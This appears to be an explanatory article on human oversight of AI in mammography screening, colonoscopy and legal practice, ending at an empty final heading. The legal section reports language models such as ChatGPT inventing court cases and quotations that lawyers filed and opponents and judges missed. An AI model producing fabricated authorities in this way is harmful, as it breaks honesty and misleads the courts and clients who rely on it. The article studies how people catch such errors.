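*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MASAI trial worked. Between April 2021 and December 2022, four sites in southwest Sweden randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to screening with Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations that scored 1 to 9 got one reader, and those that scored 10 got two. Only 7.2% scored 10, so more than nine in ten had one human reader instead of two.

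The remaining reader had more help than the readers in PRAIM, and got it earlier, because the risk score was visible from the start. For examinations with scores of 8 or more, the program could also mark suspicious areas, and readers were told to switch on these marks at the end of their reading. The score was intended to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias", making readers quicker to suspect cancer when it is likely and slower when it is unlikely.

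Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the control group, or 44% fewer with AI. They found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, with almost the same number of false alarms (772 and 765). The share of examinations sent to a consensus meeting was also similar (3.8% and 3.7%). This is a little surprising because most examinations in the AI group had only one reader, but in this programme a single reader could refer a difficult case to two radiologists for a joint decision.

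When a screening programme removes a reader, the most important question is whether more cancers are missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, therefore counted interval cancers among all 105,915 women. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

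The MASAI trial tested whether AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning no worse than standard screening by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers. This design puts a limit on the possible harm, whereas an ordinary trial that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The whole interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening passed, though narrowly. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same result in absolute terms, as between 0.28 more and 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women.

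Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presented the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. Chance could easily produce a difference of this size, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* rightly describes the difference as nonsignificant. But if a hospital doesn't have enough radiologists, getting results that are about as good with 44% less reading is a strong argument for using AI.

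Sensitivity, the share of known cancers that screening found, was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but the published rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. A few might never have caused symptoms, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping anyone.

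MASAI also changed two things at once, removing the second reader and giving the first one AI. It had no group in which two readers both used AI, so it can't show what the second would still have contributed. The trial took place in one country, with one AI program and one make of X-ray machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience reading screening mammograms. The results may not carry over to readers who have never worked without AI or who have lost some of their skill while using it.

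### AI as a third reader

A German screening unit tried adding AI while keeping both radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covered 15,356 women between August 2023 and February 2024. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing any AI results. Transpara, with the same algorithm as in MASAI, analysed the images separately, and every examination it scored 10 went to the consensus conference whatever the radiologists had decided.

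The two radiologists and the Transpara software together found 115 cancers. The radiologists marked 105 of them and the software marked 102, so ten were found only by the software and 13 only by the radiologists. Adding the software also increased conference cases from 1,403 to 2,264 and recalls from 689 to 838.

Transpara and the human readers seemed to miss different cancers. The nine invasive cancers that only Transpara found were all of a relatively slow-growing type, while the 13 it missed included four triple-negative cancers, which are often aggressive. Transpara also found 13 of 14 lobular cancers, a type that can be subtle on a mammogram, while an average human reader found seven. But these numbers are small, and MASAI doesn't support the pattern. Screening in its AI group detected more triple-negative cancers than screening in the control group (16 against 6) and fewer lobular ones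 (31 against 40).

Nobody saw the AI results during the first reading, so the study allows a rough estimate of *r*, the correlation between two readers' misses. An average radiologist missed 23.5% of the 115 cancers. If two radiologists' misses were independent, both would miss 5.5% of the cancers, but both actually missed 8.7%, so *r* is about 0.18. Transpara missed 11.3%. Transpara and an average radiologist would both have missed about 4%, compared with 2.7% if their misses were independent, so *r* for that pair is about 0.1.

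On this count, a radiologist and the software overlap less in their misses than two radiologists do. But the 115 cancers don't include any that all three readers missed. If there were just ten of those, both correlations would be about 0.35, and the software would no longer be the more independent second reader. A radiologist with the software would still miss fewer cancers than two radiologists, because Transpara alone misses fewer than an average reader. Lehnen and colleagues found that this pair missed four or five cancers instead of ten, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

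In ScreenTrustCAD, a larger Swedish study, one radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers and two radiologists found 250, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*.

### When the conference overrules the AI

These gains depend on people at the conference taking the AI's findings seriously, which they were reluctant to do in ScreenTrustCAD. Consensus discussions led to recall for 14.2% of the examinations that only a radiologist had flagged, but for only 4.6% of those that only the AI had flagged, according to Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling, even when the*. Cancer was found in 22% of the AI-only recalls, compared with 3.4% of the radiologist-only recalls. Multiplying the rates gives about one cancer found per 100 AI-only flags and one per 200 radiologist-only flags.

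Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, measured how much such scepticism can reduce cancer detection. They took old mammograms from two London screening centres, replaced the second reader's decision with that of a Google AI system, and asked 22 readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. More than three years of follow-up showed which women had later developed cancer. Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, while two human readers flagged 15.4%. After arbitration the figures were 8.8% and 5.9%, so most of the AI's advantage in finding these cancers early was lost.

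The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. The location of the cancer was on record for 84 of them. In 36 of those cases the AI had marked the wrong place, so the arbitrators had good reason to doubt it. In 44 it had marked the right place, though in 20 of these it had marked other places too. Without arbitration, the first reader and the AI would have recalled almost 12% of the women without cancer, and arbitration cut that to about 3%. However, the number of arbitrations rose by 53%, and it more than doubled at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements.

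In Aberdeen, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple*) released the AI's result only after normal double reading and arbitration. Among 10,889 women, the AI flagged 1,345 whom the humans had not recalled. Reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 more cancers. Arbitrators had already considered and dismissed four of the 11. Most of the additional reviews took less than 30 seconds, and the most common reason for rejecting a flag was that the area looked the same on earlier mammograms.

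The Aberdeen reviewers recalled 4% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, and the conference in Lehnen and colleagues' study recalled 17%. In PRAIM, 24% of the alerts that radiologists saw led to a recall. Much of this variation comes from how readily each system flags examinations. The one in Aberdeen flagged 12% of all examinations that the humans had passed, whereas Vara's alerts covered only the most suspicious 1.5%. PRAIM may also have had an advantage in how it handled disagreement, because a radiologist who accepted an alert took part in the conference and could explain what had changed their mind. When AI is a separate reader, the conference has only a score and a mark on the image, and no participant is committed to defending them.

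### When readers see the AI's result

| Design | Humans reading most examinations | When they see the AI's result |
|---|---|---|
| PRAIM, mixed pair | Two | One sees a "normal" tag before reading or an alert afterwards; the other should see neither |
| PRAIM, both with AI | Two | Both see the tag before reading or the alert afterwards |
| MASAI | One | Risk score before reading, marks at the end |
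| Lehnen and colleagues | Two | At the conference |
| Warren and colleagues | One | At arbitration |

Lehnen and colleagues' design protects independence best, because three readers form an opinion before any of them learns another's. But the radiologists learned at each conference what the AI tends to flag, and this may have influenced their later readings. Warren and colleagues' design keeps the first reader and the AI independent of each other but omits the second human opinion.

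In PRAIM, the timing of the alert helps because radiologists see it only after making a judgement, so it can add a suspicion but can't remove one. The "normal" tag works less well because they see it first. When both readers use AI, both start a tagged examination expecting to find nothing, and they may both overlook a cancer that the software missed. In a mixed pair, at least one reader should start without that expectation.

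MASAI removes most of this independence by design. If a cancer gets a low score, only one person reads the mammogram, and that reader has already seen the score. The interval cancer results suggest that this did little harm overall, at least with experienced readers. But false reassurance may be harder to correct than a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that researchers who tested how wrong AI suggestions affect mammogram readers advised companies to concentrate on avoiding missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms on their own.

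Even when radiologists can't see the AI's result, their errors aren't fully independent of the AI's. Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study in which radiologists made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI's result was least certain.

Readers can also become less independent of an AI system as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists at an American hospital system who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs. They rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right or stopped checking it as carefully, and the data can't separate the two. PRAIM's radiologists, who rejected half of their alerts, were also new to their software. If they have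 since become as accepting as the American radiologists, they will be finding more of the cancers that the AI flags, but when both readers in a pair use it, the second reading will add less.

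## Colonoscopy in Poland: what doctors detect when the AI is switched off

A breast screening programme can keep one of its two readers away from AI, but this helps only if that reader still works well without it. The most direct evidence on whether regular AI users still work well without it comes from colonoscopy. A doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopist usually works without a second reader. AI software analyses the live video and marks possible growths on the screen.

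The standard measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies

When doctors have higher adenoma detection rates, fewer of their patients later develop or die of bowel cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal *Endoscopy*, explains that this is probably because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the bowel. But nobody knows how many adenomas were there to find, so a falling rate can mean that doctors are missing more or that their patients have fewer. Much of the argument about the Polish results is over which of these happened.

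### A fall of six points

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. In a trial at these centres, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

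Before the AI arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.284 × 0.716 / 795 + 0.224 × 0.776 / 648) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points, so the fall of 6.0 points is about 2.6 standard errors. If nothing had really changed, chance would produce a gap this large in either direction less than 1% of the time. This simple calculation treats every examination as independent, although 19 doctors did all of them. When Budzyń and colleagues allowed for differences between doctors and for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the introduction (95% range 11% to 47%).

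With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients (25.3%). That is slightly lower than the rate before they had AI, though the difference could be chance. It is still odd, because a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises the rate by about 8 percentage points. Perhaps something else lowered detection whether the AI was on or off, or perhaps the doctors had begun searching less carefully and the AI only partly made up for it.

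The fall was also uneven. Detection rates fell at all four centres and only four doctors improved, but the rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which Budzyń and colleagues say could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

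### Patients, workload and time

The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that tired or hurried doctors could explain the lower rate. However, Poland had suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for people on their waiting lists. The study didn't count screening examinations, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by much less than the number of diagnostic colonoscopies. The suspension could also have changed which patients came, which may matter more than the workload.

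The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall. There were more men in the second period, which should raise the detection rate, and the patients were slightly younger, which should lower it. Adjusting for both barely changed the estimate. But the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, suspects that unrecorded differences remain and notes that it is unclear from the study whether the later patients examined without AI were chosen at random. The researchers also didn't know how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the scope, which would have helped to distinguish hurried examinations from careless ones.

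The study also found that adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which was not statistically significant, while advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones, stayed at 0.06. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the figure for all adenomas only weakly supports that view, because it fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall was not significant because the number of adenomas varies so much from patient to patient.

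A better argument against skill loss is that, among patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, they found an average of 1.91 before AI was introduced and 1.92 after. If half of the patients with adenomas have one and half have three, and a doctor's chance of finding each adenoma drops from 80% to 60%, that average would fall from 1.79 to 1.56. A steady average fits better with a change in the patients, or with doctors who lost concentration for whole examinations at a time. But the study was too small to settle this, because a fall of up to 0.34 is within its margin of error.

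Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years. Osmani wondered whether the doctors had just changed their habits. Experiments outside medicine show that performance can drop much faster than skill could plausibly decay. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people solved 12 problems with AI and then had to work without it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems, and gave up on more, than people who had never had AI. In the first experiment, more people dropped out of the comparison group, which may have exaggerated the gap. The researchers addressed this in a second experiment.

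### What the letters added

In a letter published under the study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and to schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off.

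The Polish doctors were already getting regular practice without AI. In the second period, they did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without it. If AI did cause the fall in detection, this practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice sessions would probably need to include feedback on what the doctor missed.

In a letter printed alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried that doctors wait for the AI's marks when they should be searching. They cited an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled less far across the image when AI was on, though it doesn't show whether the habit persists afterwards. They also brought up serrated polyps, which the Polish study had left out of its detection rate. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori replied that any loss might be greater for these polyps, since finding them takes more mental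 effort. They described their study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for proper trials.

### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on a Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't need a laboratory result.

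| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian rows show polyps and the Polish row shows adenomas, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the range is from 24% lower odds of detection to 12% higher, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced group's apparent improvement mostly reflects which doctors did the colonoscopies, since three of the seven did 25 or fewer in the last phase.

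Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors switched back and forth between working with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

A Japanese study had a setup closer to the Polish one, but its results are harder to reconcile with the Polish findings. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI to 2,356 similar ones without it, and tracked each group of doctors' cumulative results to detect gradual changes. Detection without AI did not decline. It improved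 among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the AI was installed, and stayed about the same among the others.

However, three years of practice might have hidden some loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the results, notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, which is wrong because the Polish study included only experienced doctors.

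The letter on *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* draws a more worrying conclusion from the Japanese data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers significantly more often without AI, and they found the cancers more than twice as often. AI might distract doctors with trivial growths, but a difference between the patients seen in each room seems at least as likely an explanation, because it is hard to see how marks on a screen would make doctors overlook more than half of the invasive cancers.

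In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez cites only the Polish study as direct evidence of clinicians losing unaided skill, and treats it as an early signal. Such evidence is scarce, but 77% of American physicians in a survey reported by Lenharo in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

Trainees may face a different problem, because AI could hide that they never learned to search properly, a concern raised in an editorial that Calafiore (2026) describes in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*. The little evidence there is suggests otherwise. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that Polish trainees taught with AI later did better colonoscopies on their own than those taught without it, but the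 study included only six endoscopists.

### Did earlier trials compare AI with weakened doctors?

Mori and his co-authors on the Polish study also drew an awkward conclusion about the trials that had persuaded hospitals to buy AI. A trial usually compares colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it. If the doctors in the unaided group also use AI on other days, and this makes them worse without it, then

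measured benefit = gain over doctors who have never used AI + loss among AI users working unaided

During the second period, AI appeared to raise detection by 2.9 points, from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the same doctors had detected 28.4% before they had AI. If AI use caused the entire six-point fall in their unaided detection, the apparent benefit came from making the comparison group worse. Zhou finds this difficult to support without checking, in each trial, whether the unaided doctors had been using AI.

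A large American study avoids the problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI with 97 that had not yet received it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Doctors with AI therefore improved on their own earlier results, and AI use could not have weakened the comparison group in the way Mori feared. The benefit is real, though some earlier trials may still have overstated it.

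The American study didn't test how well doctors at the AI sites performed with the AI switched off. A quarter of those surveyed worried about overreliance, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The veterans' health service has since decided to buy the devices for all its sites, so it will soon have few doctors who never use AI.

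### Outages and second opinions

An outage would resemble the Polish days without AI more than the last phase in Norway, because doctors would lose the tool suddenly while still used to it. They might also be less prepared than the Polish doctors, who regularly worked without it. If the Polish figures held, 1,000 colonoscopies during an outage would find adenomas in about 29 fewer patients than with AI, and 60 fewer than before the centres had AI. The harm to patients is less certain, since the detection of advanced adenomas didn't fall. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths.

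Doctors don't need a backup for every skill they lose. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, says in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) that he used to worry about young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, who didn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they can deal with many of those complications without opening it. Doctors who perform colonoscopies could likewise do without their unaided detection skills if the AI becomes reliable enough and outages stay short, because clinics can usually postpone routine examinations for a day.

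This argument doesn't work for second opinions, because a colleague asked to look without AI is there to catch the AI's mistakes. If the whole Polish fall came from missed adenomas, a doctor who used to miss them in 20% of the patients who had them would now miss them in 37%. That is close to the 40% miss rate at which, in the pair model's example, a mixed pair did no better than two practised unaided readers.

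The Norwegian and Japanese results make such a large loss doubtful for most doctors, but a hospital would struggle to identify any who had lost that much skill. It would need about 800 of a doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the AI arrived and another 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. The Polish doctors averaged 34 each in the second period. Hospitals could pool results across a department, but that would not show which doctors had declined. Testing doctors without AI on recorded examinations with known adenomas would probably be quicker, because everyone would see the same cases and the hospital could count the adenomas each doctor missed.

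## Fabricated citations in court: lawyers and judges who missed an opponent's AI errors

Since 2023, when two New York lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, other lawyers and even judges have let such citations pass. An invented case should be much easier to catch than a missed adenoma, because anyone with access to the law reports can usually check in a minute or two whether a case exists.

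### Three readings of one citation

Lawyers support their arguments by citing authorities, mostly earlier court decisions. In an appeal, the side that lost (the appellant) files an opening brief and the other side (the respondent) answers it. The lawyer who cites a case, the opposing lawyer and a judge should therefore all read it. The opposing lawyer has the strongest motive to find fault, because showing that a case doesn't support the other side's point can win the argument.

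That motive is strongest for authorities that look damaging. In the ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, says that lawyers used to be likely to double-check an opponent's citation only if it looked questionable or supported something unusual. This saved clients money, and it was fairly safe when a lawyer who gave a case's name, volume and page had almost certainly found the case somewhere. A language model can supply all three for a case that doesn't exist. Complete citations, like complex prose in scientific manuscripts, used to be a sign of work, but AI now lets people produce them without doing that work.

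### Noland v. Land of the Free

Sylvia Noland sued the owners of an office building and an event space in Los Angeles over unpaid wages and commissions, and lost without a trial. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, appealed. The California Court of Appeal considered the legal questions in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025) ordinary, but published its opinion as a warning because 21 of the 23 case quotations in Mostafavi's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real but didn't contain the quoted words, and a few didn't exist.

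One issue was whether the trial judge could consider a second motion for summary judgment, a request to decide a case without a trial. Mostafavi's brief quoted a passage on this question from *Schimmel v. Levin*. That is a real case, but the decision contains nothing about summary judgment. The California Supreme Court had settled the question against Noland in *Le Francois v. Goel*.

Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that Mostafavi had used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then run it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch errors. He hadn't read the cases himself. He told the judges he hadn't known AI could invent authorities, and they accepted that he hadn't meant to deceive them. They fined him $10,000, payable to the court, which had spent what they called excessive time looking for the fabricated authorities and then researching the issues without his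 help.

Michael Yadegari, the defendants' lawyer, had answered the appeal without noticing the fabricated citations. In the Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI hallucinations*, he said he was too busy writing his own briefs and never thought to check his opponent's citations. The judges refused his request for fees because he hadn't alerted them to the fabrications and hadn't filed a declaration of what the fees were. It is therefore unclear whether they would have awarded fees if he had filed the declaration but still missed the errors. LawNext's *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) reports that the court also denied him costs, but the judges did award the defendants their ordinary appellate costs.

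Yadegari's clients may also have missed a chance to win sooner. The judges could have struck the opening brief or dismissed the appeal, but they decided the appeal on the merits, partly because the defendants had argued the merits.

### How an invented case got into a court order

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (California Court of Appeal, 2026), Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. A friend had sent Munoz a Reddit article in which a blogger described *Marriage of Twigg* as a landmark California Supreme Court decision about emotional well-being in custody disputes. No such case exists, and the volume and page given for it lead to a criminal case.

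Munoz's lawyer, her cousin Roxanne Bonar, cited *Twigg* in a letter to Torres's lawyer, which also included a false citation to a case called *Teegarden*. She also filed a declaration in which Munoz relied on *Twigg*. Torres's lawyer answered the declaration without pointing out that the case was fictional. After a hearing, the court commissioner, who was acting as a temporary judge, ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to write up the order. The lawyer's draft cited both fake cases as grounds for ruling against her own client, and the commissioner signed it.

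Two lawyers and a judicial officer had now failed to notice that *Twigg* was fake, and Torres's lawyer had missed it twice. His side first said the cases were invented in a motion to revive his appeal, which the appeal court had dismissed for lack of an opening brief. Bonar insisted that both cases were valid, added a false date and more false references for *Twigg*, and accused her opponent of poor research. She admitted the truth about *Twigg* only after the judges told her to produce a copy. She later conceded that she might have got false information about the cases from AI tools. Nobody established where the blogger got *Twigg*, so AI may or may not have invented it.

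The appeal judges agreed that the commissioner had been wrong to rely on fictional cases. But they held that Torres had forfeited the right to raise this error because his lawyer had drafted the order and never objected. The order stood, and Bonar had to pay $5,000.

Bonar said she had assumed that citations in the trial court's official record had already been vetted. When checkers rely on each other like this, an extra check can add nothing. Suppose three people each look up only half of the cases they see. If they do so independently, one invented case in eight gets past all three. If the second and third look up none because they trust the first, half get through. In the pair model, this trust raises *r*, the correlation between misses, even if none of the checkers uses AI.

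### A co-defendant's lawyer who checked

A trademark case in New York shows how quickly a lawyer who checks an opponent's citations can find such errors. Two of the defendants, Top Experience and Affable Avenue, filed separate motions to dismiss on 20 June 2025. Two days later Top's lawyer, Joel MacMull, emailed Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, a list of false citations in Affable's brief. According to a February 2026 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, at least 13 of the cited cases didn't exist, and eight real ones didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted.

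MacMull asked Feldman to withdraw the brief and tell the court why. Feldman promised to correct it but gave no date, and twice asked MacMull to check the new draft. MacMull refused and wrote to the judge, Katherine Polk Failla. When she ordered Feldman to explain himself, his reply contained another false quotation, which she traced through Google to a law firm's article. He then submitted another brief citing a nonexistent case, which MacMull also caught.

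Failla entered default judgment against Feldman's client, Affable, which lost without a ruling on its defence. She also let MacMull apply for his fees. She did this because Feldman had repeatedly failed to verify his citations and had answered evasively, and she made clear that she did not object to lawyers using AI.

MacMull's client was on the same side of the lawsuit as Feldman's, so he lacked an opponent's usual motive to expose the errors. He may have worried that a discredited motion would harm the one he had filed on the same day. He had to write several emails and two letters to the judge to get the errors dealt with.

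Opposing lawyers catch errors too. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy court for errors in an emergency motion after its opponent, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed them out. Barago (2026) notes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* that Sullivan & Cromwell had AI policies and training requirements, but that nobody followed the policies when preparing the motion.

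### Why opposing lawyers said nothing

On 20 May 2026, appeal judges in New York asked two lawyers why they had missed an opponent's fabrications. Judith Landberg had tripped on a sidewalk and sued the city and the owner of the adjoining property. Her lawyer, Michael Sanders, filed a brief that cited at least three fictitious cases and misrepresented about ten others. The judges noticed these errors while preparing for the hearing. 404 Media's *Watch These Judges Rip Into Lawyers For Citing Cases That Don't Exist* describes the hearing.

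The property owner's lawyer said he hadn't noticed that the legal principle Sanders cited was wrong, and that he wrote his briefs to address specific issues. The city's lawyer said she had read all the briefs but concentrated on her own issue, whether the city had received prior written notice of the defect. Justice Valerie Brathwaite Nelson replied that anyone who had read the brief and looked at the cases would have realised they had to alert the court.

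The lawyers' answers are believable. Both defendants had already won in the trial court and needed only one good argument to win again, so their lawyers could do an excellent job without reading most of the cases the other side cited. The appeal judges ruled for both defendants in early June, and later that month they ordered Sanders to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500. They criticised the defendants' lawyers but didn't fine them. They awarded no costs because neither had asked for them or filed bills (Loudon, 2026, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*).

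Fabricated citations can easily go unnoticed in routine passages. In *Dec v. Mullin* (March 2026), a federal appeals case from Chicago, an immigration lawyer cited two nonexistent cases in the section on the standard of review, which explains how closely the appeal judges should examine the earlier decision. Lawyers often reuse such passages. Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, quote the lawyer's explanation that she didn't use AI and had presumably copied the passage from another brief. If so, a lawyer who hadn't used AI passed on what looked like an AI error, and the government's lawyers missed it.

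### What the rules require

Under Rule 11(b)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who presents a paper to a federal court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law. The lawyer must first make an inquiry that is reasonable in the circumstances, and the federal appeals court for New York has held that they must at least read the cases cited. But the certification covers only the papers the lawyer presents, and Rule 3.3, on honesty towards the court, concerns only what a lawyer knows.

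Rule 8.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, on which states base their own, requires lawyers to tell the disciplinary authority when they know that another lawyer has broken the rules in a way that raises a substantial question about honesty or fitness. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* explains that lawyers have no matching duty to investigate or police an opponent's filings. A lawyer who doesn't look up the citations won't have the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. Even a lawyer who finds a fake citation may not know whether it was an honest mistake or serious misconduct.

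Hoffee and Berman identify an exception for lawyers who repeat an opponent's fake case in a signed response. Those lawyers have presented the case to the court, so Rule 11 could apply. Torres's lawyer did something similar in a state court when she put *Twigg* into the draft order.

Judges have begun to ask more of lawyers than the written rules do. In July 2025 a federal judge in Texas wrote in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* that all parties were expected to alert the court to fake citations. That ruling came before *Noland*, which LawNext suggested might be the first decision to touch on a duty to detect an opponent's fakes. In November 2025 a Minnesota court went further in *Nuvola v. Wright*, stating that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites. It didn't penalise the lawyer who had failed to do so, because he hadn't cited any fake cases himself. The judges in *Dec*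 wrote that the opposing lawyers' silence "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". At the hearing in *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, which the same court decided in June 2026, the judges asked a government lawyer whether the government should have noticed the errors in its opponent's brief. Roughly half the cases cited in that brief were nonexistent or mislabelled.

The title of Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* overstates the duty, but its argument that checking an opponent's citations protects lawyers financially is sound. Wilkinson calls punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate a "slippery slope". For now, lawyers who don't check break no general written rule, but they risk criticism, lost fees and, as Torres found, a lost argument on appeal.

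The court rules adopted in 2026 also put the duty to verify on the person who files. New York's new Part 161 protects lawyers' freedom to use AI in preparing court papers, provided they meet their existing duties. Flanagan's *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance* (2026) reports that it also offers judges a model rule for their own courtrooms, requiring anyone who uses AI to independently make sure that the paper contains no fabricated material. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a new requirement in another state that filers verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. In *Torres Campos*, the judges recommended that California consider verification rules for judges as well as lawyers, particularly for orders that the parties draft.

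### Who pays for the checking

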